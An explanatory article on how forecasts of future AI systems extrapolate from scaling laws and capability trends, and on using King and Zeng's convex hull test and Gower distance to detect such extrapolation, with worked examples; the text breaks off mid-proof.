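# Detecting when forecasts about future AI systems extrapolate beyond observed data

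## How forecasts about future AI systems are made

Most quantitative forecasts about future AI systems start with measurements of existing systems. A forecaster fits a curve to these measurements and extends it to a point where nobody has a measurement yet, such as a training run a hundred times larger or a system due in 2030. Developers use these forecasts to plan expensive training runs, and policy researchers use them to judge how soon certain capabilities might arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count trends in computing power and the regularity of past scaling results among the inputs that have real predictive value.

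The curve is a statistical model with a few unknown constants, which the forecaster sets so that the model matches past data. Its predictions come partly from those data and partly from the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. So a reader of a forecast wants to know which part comes from data, which part comes from the assumption, and how the assumption affects the error bars.

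### One forecast, step by step

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Their loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Suppose a developer wants to forecast the loss of a language model much larger than any it has trained.

The developer first chooses predictors, the variables used to compute the forecast. Two obvious ones are the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside the AI model), and the number of training tokens, D. Together they largely determine the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, which is about 6 × N × D for a standard language model. Each past training run is a point with coordinates N and D and a measured loss. The future system, or target, is another such point, but its loss has not been measured yet.

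Then the developer needs a functional form, meaning a type of curve whose constants are still open. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Researchers call a formula such as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b a scaling law. L is the model's loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

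The next step is fitting, in which a computer searches for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones across all runs, while limiting the influence of unusual runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains such a fit to runs by Hoffmann and colleagues on C4, a public collection of web text. With the two exponents required to be equal, the fit gave A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488, E ≈ 1.87 and a = b ≈ 0.353. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters cut the size penalty to about 44% of what it was.

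The last step is to insert the target's values into the formula. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is about 0.078 and the data penalty about 0.077, so the forecast loss is 1.87 + 0.078 + 0.077, or roughly 2.02. The same formula gives 2.56 for a run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which takes 1/4,900 of the compute.

More than nine tenths of the forecast loss of 2.02 is the floor, E, because the penalties are small at the target. No run reached this floor, so it can be inferred only from how losses flatten as runs grow. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) points out that uncertainty about the floor is linked to uncertainty about the other constants. A slightly higher floor with slightly steeper exponents would fit the observed runs almost as well.

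The forecast is also an extrapolation. Statisticians call a prediction an interpolation when its target lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the observed points, and an extrapolation when it lies outside. With a single predictor, the hull is the range from the smallest observation to the largest. With several predictors, checking whether the target lies inside the hull takes a short computation. That computation is unnecessary here because 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens both exceed the largest values in the 400 runs.

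Extrapolating far beyond the observed data can work. In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to estimate the best size for a language model trained with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times more. That was the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They concluded that Gopher was about four times too large for its budget and had been trained on too little text. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It was less certain how much smaller than Gopher the model should be. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best size in three ways, using overlapping sets of runs, and found that it grew at similar rates, as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. But at Gopher's budget, one of these methods, a fitted loss formula, put the best size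 at 40 billion parameters, well under the 70 billion they chose.

### Benchmark scores and release dates

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss as such. They want to know whether a system will pass an exam or repair a program, and for that researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Some forecasters fit the score directly to compute. Others go through loss in two steps, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) does, following earlier work. A scaling law first gives the loss on the correct answers from N and D. An S-shaped curve then turns that loss into a score:

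score = c + d/(1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here c is the score of a very weak system, c + d is the ceiling, L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The second curve's constants and shape can also be wrong, and any error in the first curve carries over into it. A forecaster who has seen only weak systems has little evidence of where the ceiling is. According to *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier predictions of benchmark scores from compute were single numbers with no statement of uncertainty.

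Capability trends use release date as the predictor, instead of compute or loss. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The paper gives each AI system a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

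Extrapolating from 110 minutes to one working month (167 hours) requires a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings, which would take about 3.7 years at 207 days each. Because o3 sits above the fitted line, the line reaches one month somewhat later, and the paper's central estimate is mid-2029.

When a forecast extends a trend over time, the date stands in for the causes of progress that have grown along with it, including compute, data, research effort and money. The trend holds only as long as their combined effect continues at the old pace. Kwa and colleagues note that training aimed at long autonomous tasks, or the automation of AI research, could speed the trend up, and that limits on compute growth could slow it down.

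Measurements also become less reliable for the most capable systems. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) revised the doubling time only slightly, to 196.5 days. Since May 2026, however, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, therefore excludes AI models above that limit from its fit, but extends the fitted line to tasks of 2,000 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters at the end of 2026 therefore have the least usable data on the strongest systems, which are the closest to the future systems they are trying to forecast.

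### Curves that agree on the data and part beyond it

A fitted formula returns an answer for any input, and nothing in the arithmetic shows where the evidence stops. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng (2006), starts from this problem and discusses forecasts and what-if questions in general. For example, if a straight line fitted to survey data implies that one more year of schooling raises annual income by $1,000, it also implies that fifty more years raise it by $50,000.

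Error bars usually widen with distance from the data, but they don't fully reveal the problem, because the usual confidence interval assumes that the functional form is right everywhere. Researchers can check the form only in or near the data. King and Zeng describe such assumptions as "verifiable only locally".

Their illustration has a single predictor and two curves, a straight line and a quadratic. Within the observed data, the two are so close that no test could tell them apart. Farther out, the quadratic bends away and soon leaves the line's confidence interval. If the quadratic is correct, a forecast based on the line will miss by more than its error bars allow. The interval is calculated correctly, but it covers only the error to expect if the true relationship is a line.

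King and Zeng call the gap between two such predictions model dependence, meaning how much the answer changes between statistical models that fit the observed data about equally well. They also prove that its upper limit grows with distance from the data. In their view, choosing a curve more carefully does not help far from the data, because there are no observations there to compare the candidates with. A forecaster needs new data, a better theory or a different question.

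Early data on an AI trend can fit both an exponential curve and an S-shaped (logistic) curve, because the two look alike at first. Suppose time horizons follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling 100 times higher than the latest measurement. At that measurement, the curve is 1% below the matching exponential, a difference far too small to detect given the wide error bars on each system's time horizon. After the exponential doubles ten more times, it is about eleven times higher than the S-shaped curve. METR chose not to fit an S-shaped curve partly because small differences in the early data would produce wildly different ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Both points seem fair, and they justify using the exponential to summarize past data. But they don't establish where a ceiling might be, and the exponential's error bars don't account for one.

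Scaling laws have the same difficulty in a milder form. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed the training runs by Hoffmann and colleagues. The formula with E, A and B describes the data well when it is fitted to all the runs. But when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew.

### Four sources of error

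The statistician Rob Hyndman lists four ways for a forecast to go wrong on the blog Hyndsight, in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). Carried over to AI systems, they are:

1. Noise in the observations. Two training runs with the same N and D end at slightly different losses, and a repeated test gives a slightly different score.
2. Uncertainty in the fitted constants. A different sample of past systems would have produced a somewhat different exponent or doubling time.
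3. The choice of functional form. The truth may be a quadratic where the forecaster drew a line.
4. Change in the process that produced the data. If developers alter the architecture, the data mixture or the later stages of training, a curve that described the old systems perfectly may not describe the new ones.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Ideally it would account for all four sources of uncertainty, but ordinary intervals cover at most noise and uncertainty in the fitted constants. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), intervals from ordinary regression usually include both, while standard time series intervals typically include only noise. For one common family of time series methods, Hyndman found that nominal 95% intervals contained between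 71% and 87% of later observations.

Some recent AI papers state what their error bars omit. *M3* (2026), on an AI model of financial markets, fits a scaling law to 20 training runs and gives a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.49 for the exponent on parameters. This interval is wide enough that a thousandfold increase in parameters would leave 14% of the penalty for limited model size at one end and 3.5% at the other. *M3* states that the interval holds only if the assumed form of the law is right. The interval also leaves out differences between repeated runs, because each configuration was trained only once. Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when AI systems will be able to do one-month tasks has an 80% interval about two years wide. They note that it excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, which account for most of their uncertainty. Fitting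 the line only to systems from 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to around 2027, outside the interval, but they place little confidence in this result because it rests on only seven systems.

Chatfield (1998) argues in *Prediction Intervals* that the omitted sources of uncertainty usually outweigh uncertainty about the constants, which shrinks as observations accumulate and tends to be minor except in small samples. Many AI forecasts rest on small samples; Kwa and colleagues, for example, had 12 frontier systems. Chatfield also finds it illogical that analysts search through many statistical models for the best fit, which amounts to admitting that they do not know the true one, and then compute error bars as if they did.

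Chatfield's main example is a study by the statistician David Draper of ten statistical models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen statistical model, the only part that analysts normally report. Including the other 80% would make the intervals about 2.2 times as wide, because their width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

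That factor applies to oil prices in the 1980s, and there is no reason to expect the same one for a scaling law. Forecasters in older fields can estimate their own factor from a long record of past forecasts and outcomes. AI has almost no such record yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But a forecaster can establish where the target lies in relation to the data without waiting for outcomes.

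## The convex hull test for extrapolation

With a single predictor, the range of the data shows whether a forecast is an extrapolation. With two predictors, the convex hull is a polygon. If each training run is a pin on a board, with parameters along one axis and training tokens along the other, the hull is the shape made by a rubber band stretched around all the pins. A target can lie within the range of each predictor and still fall outside the hull, because its combination of values is new. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose the patients in a data set are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients among them are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient lies outside the hull, even though the data set includes Hispanic patients and its age range covers 50.

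With three predictors, the convex hull resembles shrink wrap around a cloud of points. With more than three, it can't be pictured, but the definition is the same. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the data, and it consists of every weighted average of the data points with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

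### Searching for weights

Computing the hull to check whether a target lies inside it quickly becomes impossible as predictors are added. With n data points and k predictors, the hull's surface can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which is about 10^13 for 400 training runs and ten predictors.

King and Zeng found a way to avoid computing the hull at all. They check directly whether the target is a weighted average of the data points. If the data points are x1 to xn and the target is x, they look for weights w1 to wn such that:

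- w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn = x
- w1 + w2 + … + wn = 1
- no weight is negative

The first line stands for one equation per predictor, so k predictors give k + 1 equations in total. With 400 runs and two predictors, for example, there are 400 weights to find and three equations to satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints of this kind, either finds suitable weights or proves that there are none. The computation takes seconds, even with very many predictors. Several sets of weights may work, and any one of them shows that the target is inside the hull.

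When the target is not a weighted average of the observations, a straight line (or, with more than two predictors, a flat surface) separates it from all the data. This means that some weighted sum of the predictors is higher for the target than for any observation. Finding that sum is useful because it shows in what respect the target is new.

The test uses only the values of the predictors, with no losses, benchmark scores or functional form. A forecaster can therefore run it before fitting a model, and the result holds for every outcome predicted from the same predictors.

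### Three pilot runs and two targets

Suppose a developer has finished three small training runs and wants to forecast the loss of two other AI models. The table gives parameters (N) and tokens (D) as powers of ten, and compute from the usual formula, 6 × N × D.

| | log10 parameters | log10 tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Run 2 | 8 | 11 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Run 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 × 10^19 |
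| Larger target | 9.5 | 10.5 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Smaller target | 9 | 9.5 | 1.9 × 10^19 |

Both targets lie within the range of each predictor, which is 8 to 10 for parameters and 9 to 11 for tokens. For the larger target, the weights must satisfy:

- 8·w1 + 8·w2 + 10·w3 = 9.5
- 9·w1 + 11·w2 + 9·w3 = 10.5
- w1 + w2 + w3 = 1

Because the weights sum to 1, the first equation reduces to 8 + 2·w3 = 9.5, so w3 = 0.75. The second reduces to 9 + 2·w2 = 10.5, so w2 = 0.75, which leaves w1 = −0.5. With three runs and two predictors, this is the only solution, and w1 is negative, so the larger target is outside the hull. The same steps for the smaller target give weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so it is inside.

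The hull here is a triangle whose long side runs from run 2 to run 3. The two logarithms add up to 19 everywhere on that side, and to 20 for the larger target. Their sum is the logarithm of N × D, so the larger target is new in how much compute it uses. The developer has trained a small AI model on a lot of text and a large one on little text, but has never trained a model this large on this much text.

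The scaling law fitted to C4 text predicts final losses of 3.64, 2.85 and 3.01 for the three runs. It predicts a loss of 2.88 for the smaller target, which is within the range of those runs, and 2.39 for the larger target, which is well below all three. No average of the three losses can be that low, so a forecast of 2.39 has to come from the assumed shape of the curve.

### Questions about democracy

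King and Zeng built the test for political science, where data sets often have too many predictors to plot. Their main application concerns the effects of democratic government and uses data on countries around the world from a research group called the State Failure Task Force. The predictors were the type of government, trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature.

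An estimate of the effect of democracy implicitly compares each country with a hypothetical one that has a different government but is otherwise the same. The test shows whether that hypothetical country lies within the hull of the real ones. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 lay outside because the data contained no autocracies similar enough to Canada in other ways. Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 was also outside. Poland as an autocracy in 1990, just after it had become a democracy, lay inside, as did Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, just before it became one.

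These four answers match common sense, which is some reassurance that the test works. King and Zeng got a more surprising result when they switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the resulting 5,814 hypothetical country-years (one country in one year) lay inside the hull. The share was 53% for full democracies switched to autocracies, but fewer than 18% for autocracies switched to full democracies. When autocracies were switched only to partial democracies, a smaller change, 62% stayed inside the hull.

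The finding applies to any outcome, such as state failure or war, as long as the researcher uses similar predictors. King and Zeng looked for recent articles with overlapping predictors and stopped after finding 20. In a companion paper, *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), they extended the analysis to United Nations peacebuilding and concluded that many scholars were unknowingly relying more on their modeling assumptions than on their data.

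Extrapolation can be common in AI forecasts without anyone noticing. Each hypothetical country combined values from real countries in an unusual way. Similarly, a forecast for a language model of ordinary size, trained on an ordinary amount of text, can be an extrapolation if that combination is unusual.

A single outlier can stretch the hull enough to bring a distant target inside it, so King and Zeng assume that the analyst has already removed outliers. If a target falls outside the hull even with an outlier included, the finding of extrapolation is more secure.

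### Raw numbers or logarithms

The result of the test can change when predictors are put on a logarithmic scale, because the hull has straight sides and taking logarithms bends straight lines. Changing units, such as from millions of parameters to billions, does not affect the result because it multiplies every value of that predictor by the same factor, which keeps straight lines straight.

The example above used logarithms as coordinates. In raw numbers, run 1 has 100 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, run 2 has 100 million and 100 billion, and run 3 has 10 billion and 1 billion. The larger target has about 3.2 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens. Solving the same equations with these numbers gives weights of about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. All are positive, so the larger target is now inside the hull, even though it needs ten times the compute of the largest pilot runs. Some other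 points in the raw hull need about 25 times as much.

This happens because compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens. In raw numbers, the midpoint between run 2 and run 3 is an AI model with about 5 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. Each value is about half the maximum for its predictor, but together they require far more compute than either run used. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a weighted average of sums cannot exceed the largest of them, so no point inside the logarithmic hull needs more compute than the run that used the most.

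Logarithms suit scaling laws for other reasons too. In a power law, each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the size penalty by the same factor, whether from 10 million to 100 million or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale therefore have equal proportional effects. On a raw scale, the small runs crowd into one corner, even though they carry most of the information about the curve's slope. Zhao and Ren find that uncertainty about the exponent widens a loss forecast in step with the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs. Developers also tend to space their experiments by constant factors, such as the factor of √2 used in *Predictable Scale*, discussed below.

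A forecaster could also use the scaling law's own terms, 1/N^a and 1/D^b, as coordinates, since the additive law is exactly linear in them. With both exponents at 0.353, the weights for the larger target are about −0.75, 0.88 and 0.88, which puts it outside the hull by a wider margin than in logarithms. But logarithms are more practical, because these coordinates depend on exponents that the forecaster has yet to estimate.

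King and Zeng advise choosing the predictors before running the test, and adding a product or square of existing predictors only if the analyst knows that the outcome depends on it. In the example, adding compute as a third raw predictor puts the larger target outside the hull, where it belongs. Another argument for using logarithms is that adding compute then doesn't change the result, because the logarithm of compute is the sum of the other two logarithms plus a constant.

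Release dates do not need a logarithm, because forecasters usually assume constant capability growth per year. With only one predictor, the choice of scale does not affect the test anyway, since a logarithm keeps values in the same order and a target beyond the last observation stays beyond it.

### Scaling forecasts outside the hull

On a logarithmic scale, a forecaster can spot many extrapolations without a computer. A target is outside the hull if it needs more compute than any run in the data. It is also outside if its ratio of tokens to parameters is above the highest or below the lowest ratio in the data. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the same argument about averages applies.

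The first rule covers nearly every scaling forecast of practical interest, because small runs are done to predict larger ones. The second covers cases that are easier to miss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines the ratios behind published scaling laws. One recommendation to train on 192 tokens per parameter came from a fit to runs with only 10 to 60. In another case, the runs had ratios of 20 to 200, but the targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens (a ratio of 571) and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion (385).

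The forecasts for those two targets were close. Their errors in loss on the benchmark tasks were 5.2% and 6.6%, and on four tasks the predicted accuracy was within two percentage points. According to the paper, however, a close prediction at one target doesn't show that the data can separate the effect of parameters from the effect of tokens, which a forecast at a different ratio of the two may require.

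If all runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the hull shrinks to a line, and every target with a different ratio is outside it. The same paper describes a suite of AI models trained at a single ratio. A scaling law with compute as its only predictor forecast the loss of the suite's targets with an error of 6.5%. A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an error of 231%, because the effects of the two can't be separated when they always vary together.

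Some extrapolations are far more accurate than that. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a new scaling law, Farseer, to a grid of small training runs and predicted the loss of six models well outside the grid. The largest had 25.1 billion parameters and was beyond the fitted runs by more than a factor of ten. Farseer's error was 0.47% on that model and averaged 0.50% across all six. The law by Hoffmann and colleagues had an average error of 2.68% on the same six.

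A forecast outside the hull can therefore still be very accurate. The test is useful because the error there can depend mostly on which law is chosen, as the fivefold gap between the two laws shows. Both were serious attempts to describe how loss falls with scale. *Skaling* (2026) found a similar pattern when it held out 112 high-compute runs and refitted several laws to the lower-compute runs. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Even an error of 2 or 3% can be a large share of the loss that training can still reduce, because most of a large AI model's loss is irreducible.

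### Too few predictors or too many

The convex hull test is of little use for capability trends. When release date is the only predictor, every forecast about the future is outside the hull, whether it concerns next month or 2040. The same is true when the only predictor is the compute of the largest training run to date. Adding predictors doesn't help, because a target outside the observed range of even one predictor is outside the hull of all of them together.

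The hull test identifies extrapolations but does not rank them. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) quotes a joke by Mark Twain that illustrates this problem. The lower Mississippi had been getting shorter by 1.3 miles a year. Twain calculated that it had been over 1,300,000 miles long a million years earlier and would be only a mile and three-quarters long in 742 years. Both extrapolations are absurd. A forecast of the river's length one year ahead would have been sensible, but the hull test puts it in the same category. Ranking such forecasts requires a measure of distance, which the next section covers.

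The opposite problem arises with many predictors. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) studied neural network inputs, such as images in which each pixel counts as a predictor. They argue that with more than 100 predictors, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic data set. They rely partly on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball. For the hull to have a good chance of containing a new point, the number of data points must exceed roughly 2^(k/2)/k, where k is the number of predictors and is large. With 100 predictors, that is about 11 trillion data points.

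Balestriero and colleagues took a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and passed them through a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that in standard image data sets, all test images lie outside the hull. Since neural networks classify images outside the hull very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a network will do on new data.

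The choice of coordinates also affects the result of this test. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reduced the networks' internal activity to a few dimensions and found most test samples inside the hull. But he also concluded that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

Scaling laws usually have two or three predictors, far fewer than 100, but forecasters of AI systems have only dozens or hundreds of observations, where image researchers have a million. With so few observations, new points tend to fall outside the hull at a much lower number of predictors. A theorem that James Wendel proved in 1962 illustrates this. Suppose 12 points, the number of frontier systems behind METR's trend, are drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric around its center. With two predictors, the hull of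 the points contains the center with a probability of over 99%. With six predictors, the probability is only 50%, even though the hull is more likely to contain the center than any other point. A forecaster who describes a dozen systems by six characteristics should therefore expect even typical new systems to fall outside the hull.

The success of image classifiers outside the convex hull of their training data is weak evidence that AI forecasts will be accurate outside theirs. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they combine familiar features in new ways. A future AI system is typically larger than all earlier ones, and forecasters have data from only a handful of past systems, compared with a million photographs for an image classifier.

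In *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) accept that extrapolation is common but reject the inference that it is harmless. They point out that many applications use only 10 to 50 predictors, and that the claim that all learning is extrapolation can be used to trivialize the issue. They want AI systems to report how far and in which directions they extrapolate so that experts can judge each case, but they don't want to prohibit extrapolation.

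Their method finds the point of the hull closest to the target and compares the two. On a widely used data set for predicting incomes, 52% of the test cases were outside the hull. Among those that could be moved to the hull without changing a category such as sex or country of origin, the move changed years of education by an average of 29% and weekly working hours by 27%. The share of cases outside the hull was 54% on a credit risk data set and 15% on more than a million medical records with 23 predictors. One patient in those records had a kidney function score of 5, which indicates severe disease, while the nearest point in the hull had a healthy score of 88, so any prediction for this patient had to rely on data from people with much better kidney function.

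Applying the same method to the three pilot runs shows that the point in the hull nearest the larger target is an AI model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. The target is about 3.2 times larger on both predictors, which is a modest extrapolation by the standards of scaling laws. Knowing this distance is more useful than knowing only that the target is outside the hull.

### A dispute about false alarms

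In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), Sambanis and Michaelides argued that King and Zeng's diagnostics are too severe. They tested the diagnostics on simulated data in which the treated and control groups came from the same population, so comparing the two would produce no systematic error. The hull test still classified many of the comparisons as extrapolations, and it did so more often with fewer observations or more predictors. The diagnostics were thus a poor signal of whether a causal estimate was biased.

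Sambanis and Michaelides count a prediction as an extrapolation only if the population that produced the data could never produce such a case. King and Zeng judge by the sample instead, meaning the observations the researcher actually has. In their reply, King and Zeng imagine three observations of a single predictor, at 0, 1 and 3, and a prediction at 200. By their definition, this is a massive extrapolation. By Sambanis and Michaelides's definition, it isn't one if the researcher assumes that the data follow a Poisson distribution, because that distribution gives every whole number from 0 upward a nonzero probability, so 200 belongs to the population. If the researcher assumes a normal distribution, which extends to infinity in both directions, no prediction would ever count as an extrapolation.

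King and Zeng also reran the simulations and measured how far each data point was from its nearest match in the other group. This distance grew with fewer observations and with more predictors, just as the share of extrapolations had. In their view, the test had worked correctly, because the data really were sparse. Dividing each of ten predictors into ten categories creates 10^10 combinations, and 1,000 observations can fill very few of them. They concede that the diagnostics are irrelevant to a researcher who already knows the right statistical model.

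King and Zeng's definition is more useful for forecasts about AI. The alternative requires a population that includes future systems as well as past ones, and nobody knows what that population looks like. Developers deliberately make each new AI model different from earlier ones, and usually bigger, so it is not a random draw from the distribution of earlier models.

Still, the simulations by Sambanis and Michaelides are a reason not to read too much into the result. When a target is outside the hull, a wrong functional form can make the forecast inaccurate, but the forecast can still be accurate if the form is right, as Farseer's small errors show. Before giving up on such a forecast, a forecaster should therefore look for independent support for the curve, such as a theory or a record of successful predictions at similar distances. This support is more important here than in the simulations,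 because an estimated causal effect averages over many comparisons, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, while a forecast about one AI system has no other errors to offset its own.

### Empty space inside the hull

A forecast can be unreliable even when its target is inside the hull. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, warn that a hull can contain many areas without any data, especially when the predictors are numerous or correlated. They find it plausible to define extrapolation by the density of nearby observations instead. One such method, by the statistician Giles Hooker, treats a point as an extrapolation if it is more likely to come from an even spread over the whole space than from the distribution of the data.

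Such gaps arise easily in AI data. Suppose a researcher has many small training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and the published result of one frontier model at 10^25 FLOP. A target at 10^22 FLOP lies inside the range, but it uses a thousand times more compute than the largest small run and a thousand times less than the frontier model. Observations on both sides of the target limit how far a smooth curve can stray between them, an advantage that forecasts beyond the data lack. They help much less if a benchmark score stays flat for a while and then rises steeply, because the rise could start almost anywhere in the gap. If the frontier model used a different training recipe, its result may not lie on the same curve as the small runs.

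That last difficulty would remain even if the gap were full of data. The hull is defined only over the predictors the forecaster has chosen, so a target can sit in the middle of it and still differ from every past system in architecture, data mixture or some other respect they omit.

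## Distance from the data and how far forecasts can disagree

Measuring how far a target is from the data is easy when release date is the only predictor. GPT-2 and o3, the first and last models in METR's 2025 trend, came out about six years apart. A forecast for one month after o3 goes beyond the data by a little over 1% of that span. METR's central estimate for one-month tasks is mid-2029, which goes beyond the data by about two thirds of that span.

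With several predictors, the forecaster has to combine the gaps into one number, even though parameters, tokens and dates come in different units.

### Gower distance

King and Zeng use a measure from the statistician John Gower. For each predictor, it takes the absolute difference between two points and divides it by the predictor's range, meaning the largest observed value minus the smallest. The Gower distance is the average of these ratios over all K predictors:

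distance = (1/K) × (difference 1/range 1 + … + difference K/range K)

A distance of 0.3 between two points is 30% of the distance across the data. The measure also works for yes-or-no predictors, where each ratio is 0 or 1. A target more than 1 away from even one observation is certainly outside the hull, but many targets outside the hull are closer than that.

Suppose the developer with three pilot runs adds three more. The six runs, written as (log10 parameters, log10 tokens), are at (8, 9), (8, 10), (8, 11), (9, 9), (9, 10) and (10, 9). The hull is the same triangle as before, and both predictors have a range of 2. The larger target, at (9.5, 10.5), differs from the run at (9, 10) by 0.5 on each predictor. Dividing each difference by the range gives 0.25, so the average is also 0.25.

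Each target has six such distances, one per run. King and Zeng summarize such distances by counting the share of observations within one "geometric variability" of the target. They describe geometric variability as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, which is 0.47 for the six runs. The table also includes a target the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

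| Target | Inside the hull? | Distance to nearest run | Runs within 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller target (9, 9.5) | Yes | 0.125 | 5 of 6 |
| Larger target (9.5, 10.5) | No | 0.25 | 1 of 6 |
| Chinchilla's size (10.8, 12.1) | No | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |

The Chinchilla-sized target is four times as far from its nearest run as the larger target is.

The counts depend on the threshold. Strictly, geometric variability generalizes the variance, which is half the average squared difference between observations, and King and Zeng's version of Gower's measure is treated as a squared distance. Under that definition the threshold is only 0.19, and the counts fall to two, zero and zero. The counts also depend on the scale, and in raw numbers four of the six runs would count as near the larger target.

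In King and Zeng's data on democracy, the geometric variability was about 0.12. About a quarter of the real country-years were within a distance of 0.1 of a hypothetical fully democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none were that close to a hypothetical fully democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996. Even hypothetical cases inside the hull could have little data nearby. When King and Zeng switched autocracies to partial democracies, the cases inside the hull had on average only 6% of the data within 0.1.

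King and Zeng advise researchers who are unsure of the functional form to give less weight to observations more than one geometric variability from the target, or even discard them. Forecasters who extrapolate scaling curves can't follow this advice. For the Chinchilla-sized target, it would remove all six runs. The count is still useful as a warning that the forecast depends entirely on the curve.

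The political scientist Philip Schrodt objected that regression already provides a measure of distance, the variance of the prediction error at the target. King and Zeng answered in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that this variance is correct only if the regression equation is correct, so it cannot measure how much a result depends on the equation. Schrodt also noted that a point just outside the hull can be closer to most of the data than a point in a gap inside it. King and Zeng agree, though they consider such cases rare, and they recommend using the Gower distance alongside the hull test partly to detect them.

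### A limit on disagreement

Distance from the data limits how far apart two curves, g1 and g2, can be at a target x if they fit the data about equally well. King and Zeng prove this from two assumptions. The first is that the curves give about the same prediction at the center of the data, c. The second, called a Lipschitz condition, limits how steep the curves can be. Between any two points, g1 changes by at most L1 times the distance between them, and g2 by at most L2 times that distance.

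The proof starts by adding and subtracting the two predictions at the center:

g1(x) − g2(x) = [g1(x) − g1(c)] − [g2(x) − g2(c)] + [g1(c) − g2(c)]

The first bracket is how much g1 changes between the center and the target, the second is how much g2 changes, and the third is the gap between the curves at the center. The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its parts added together, so:

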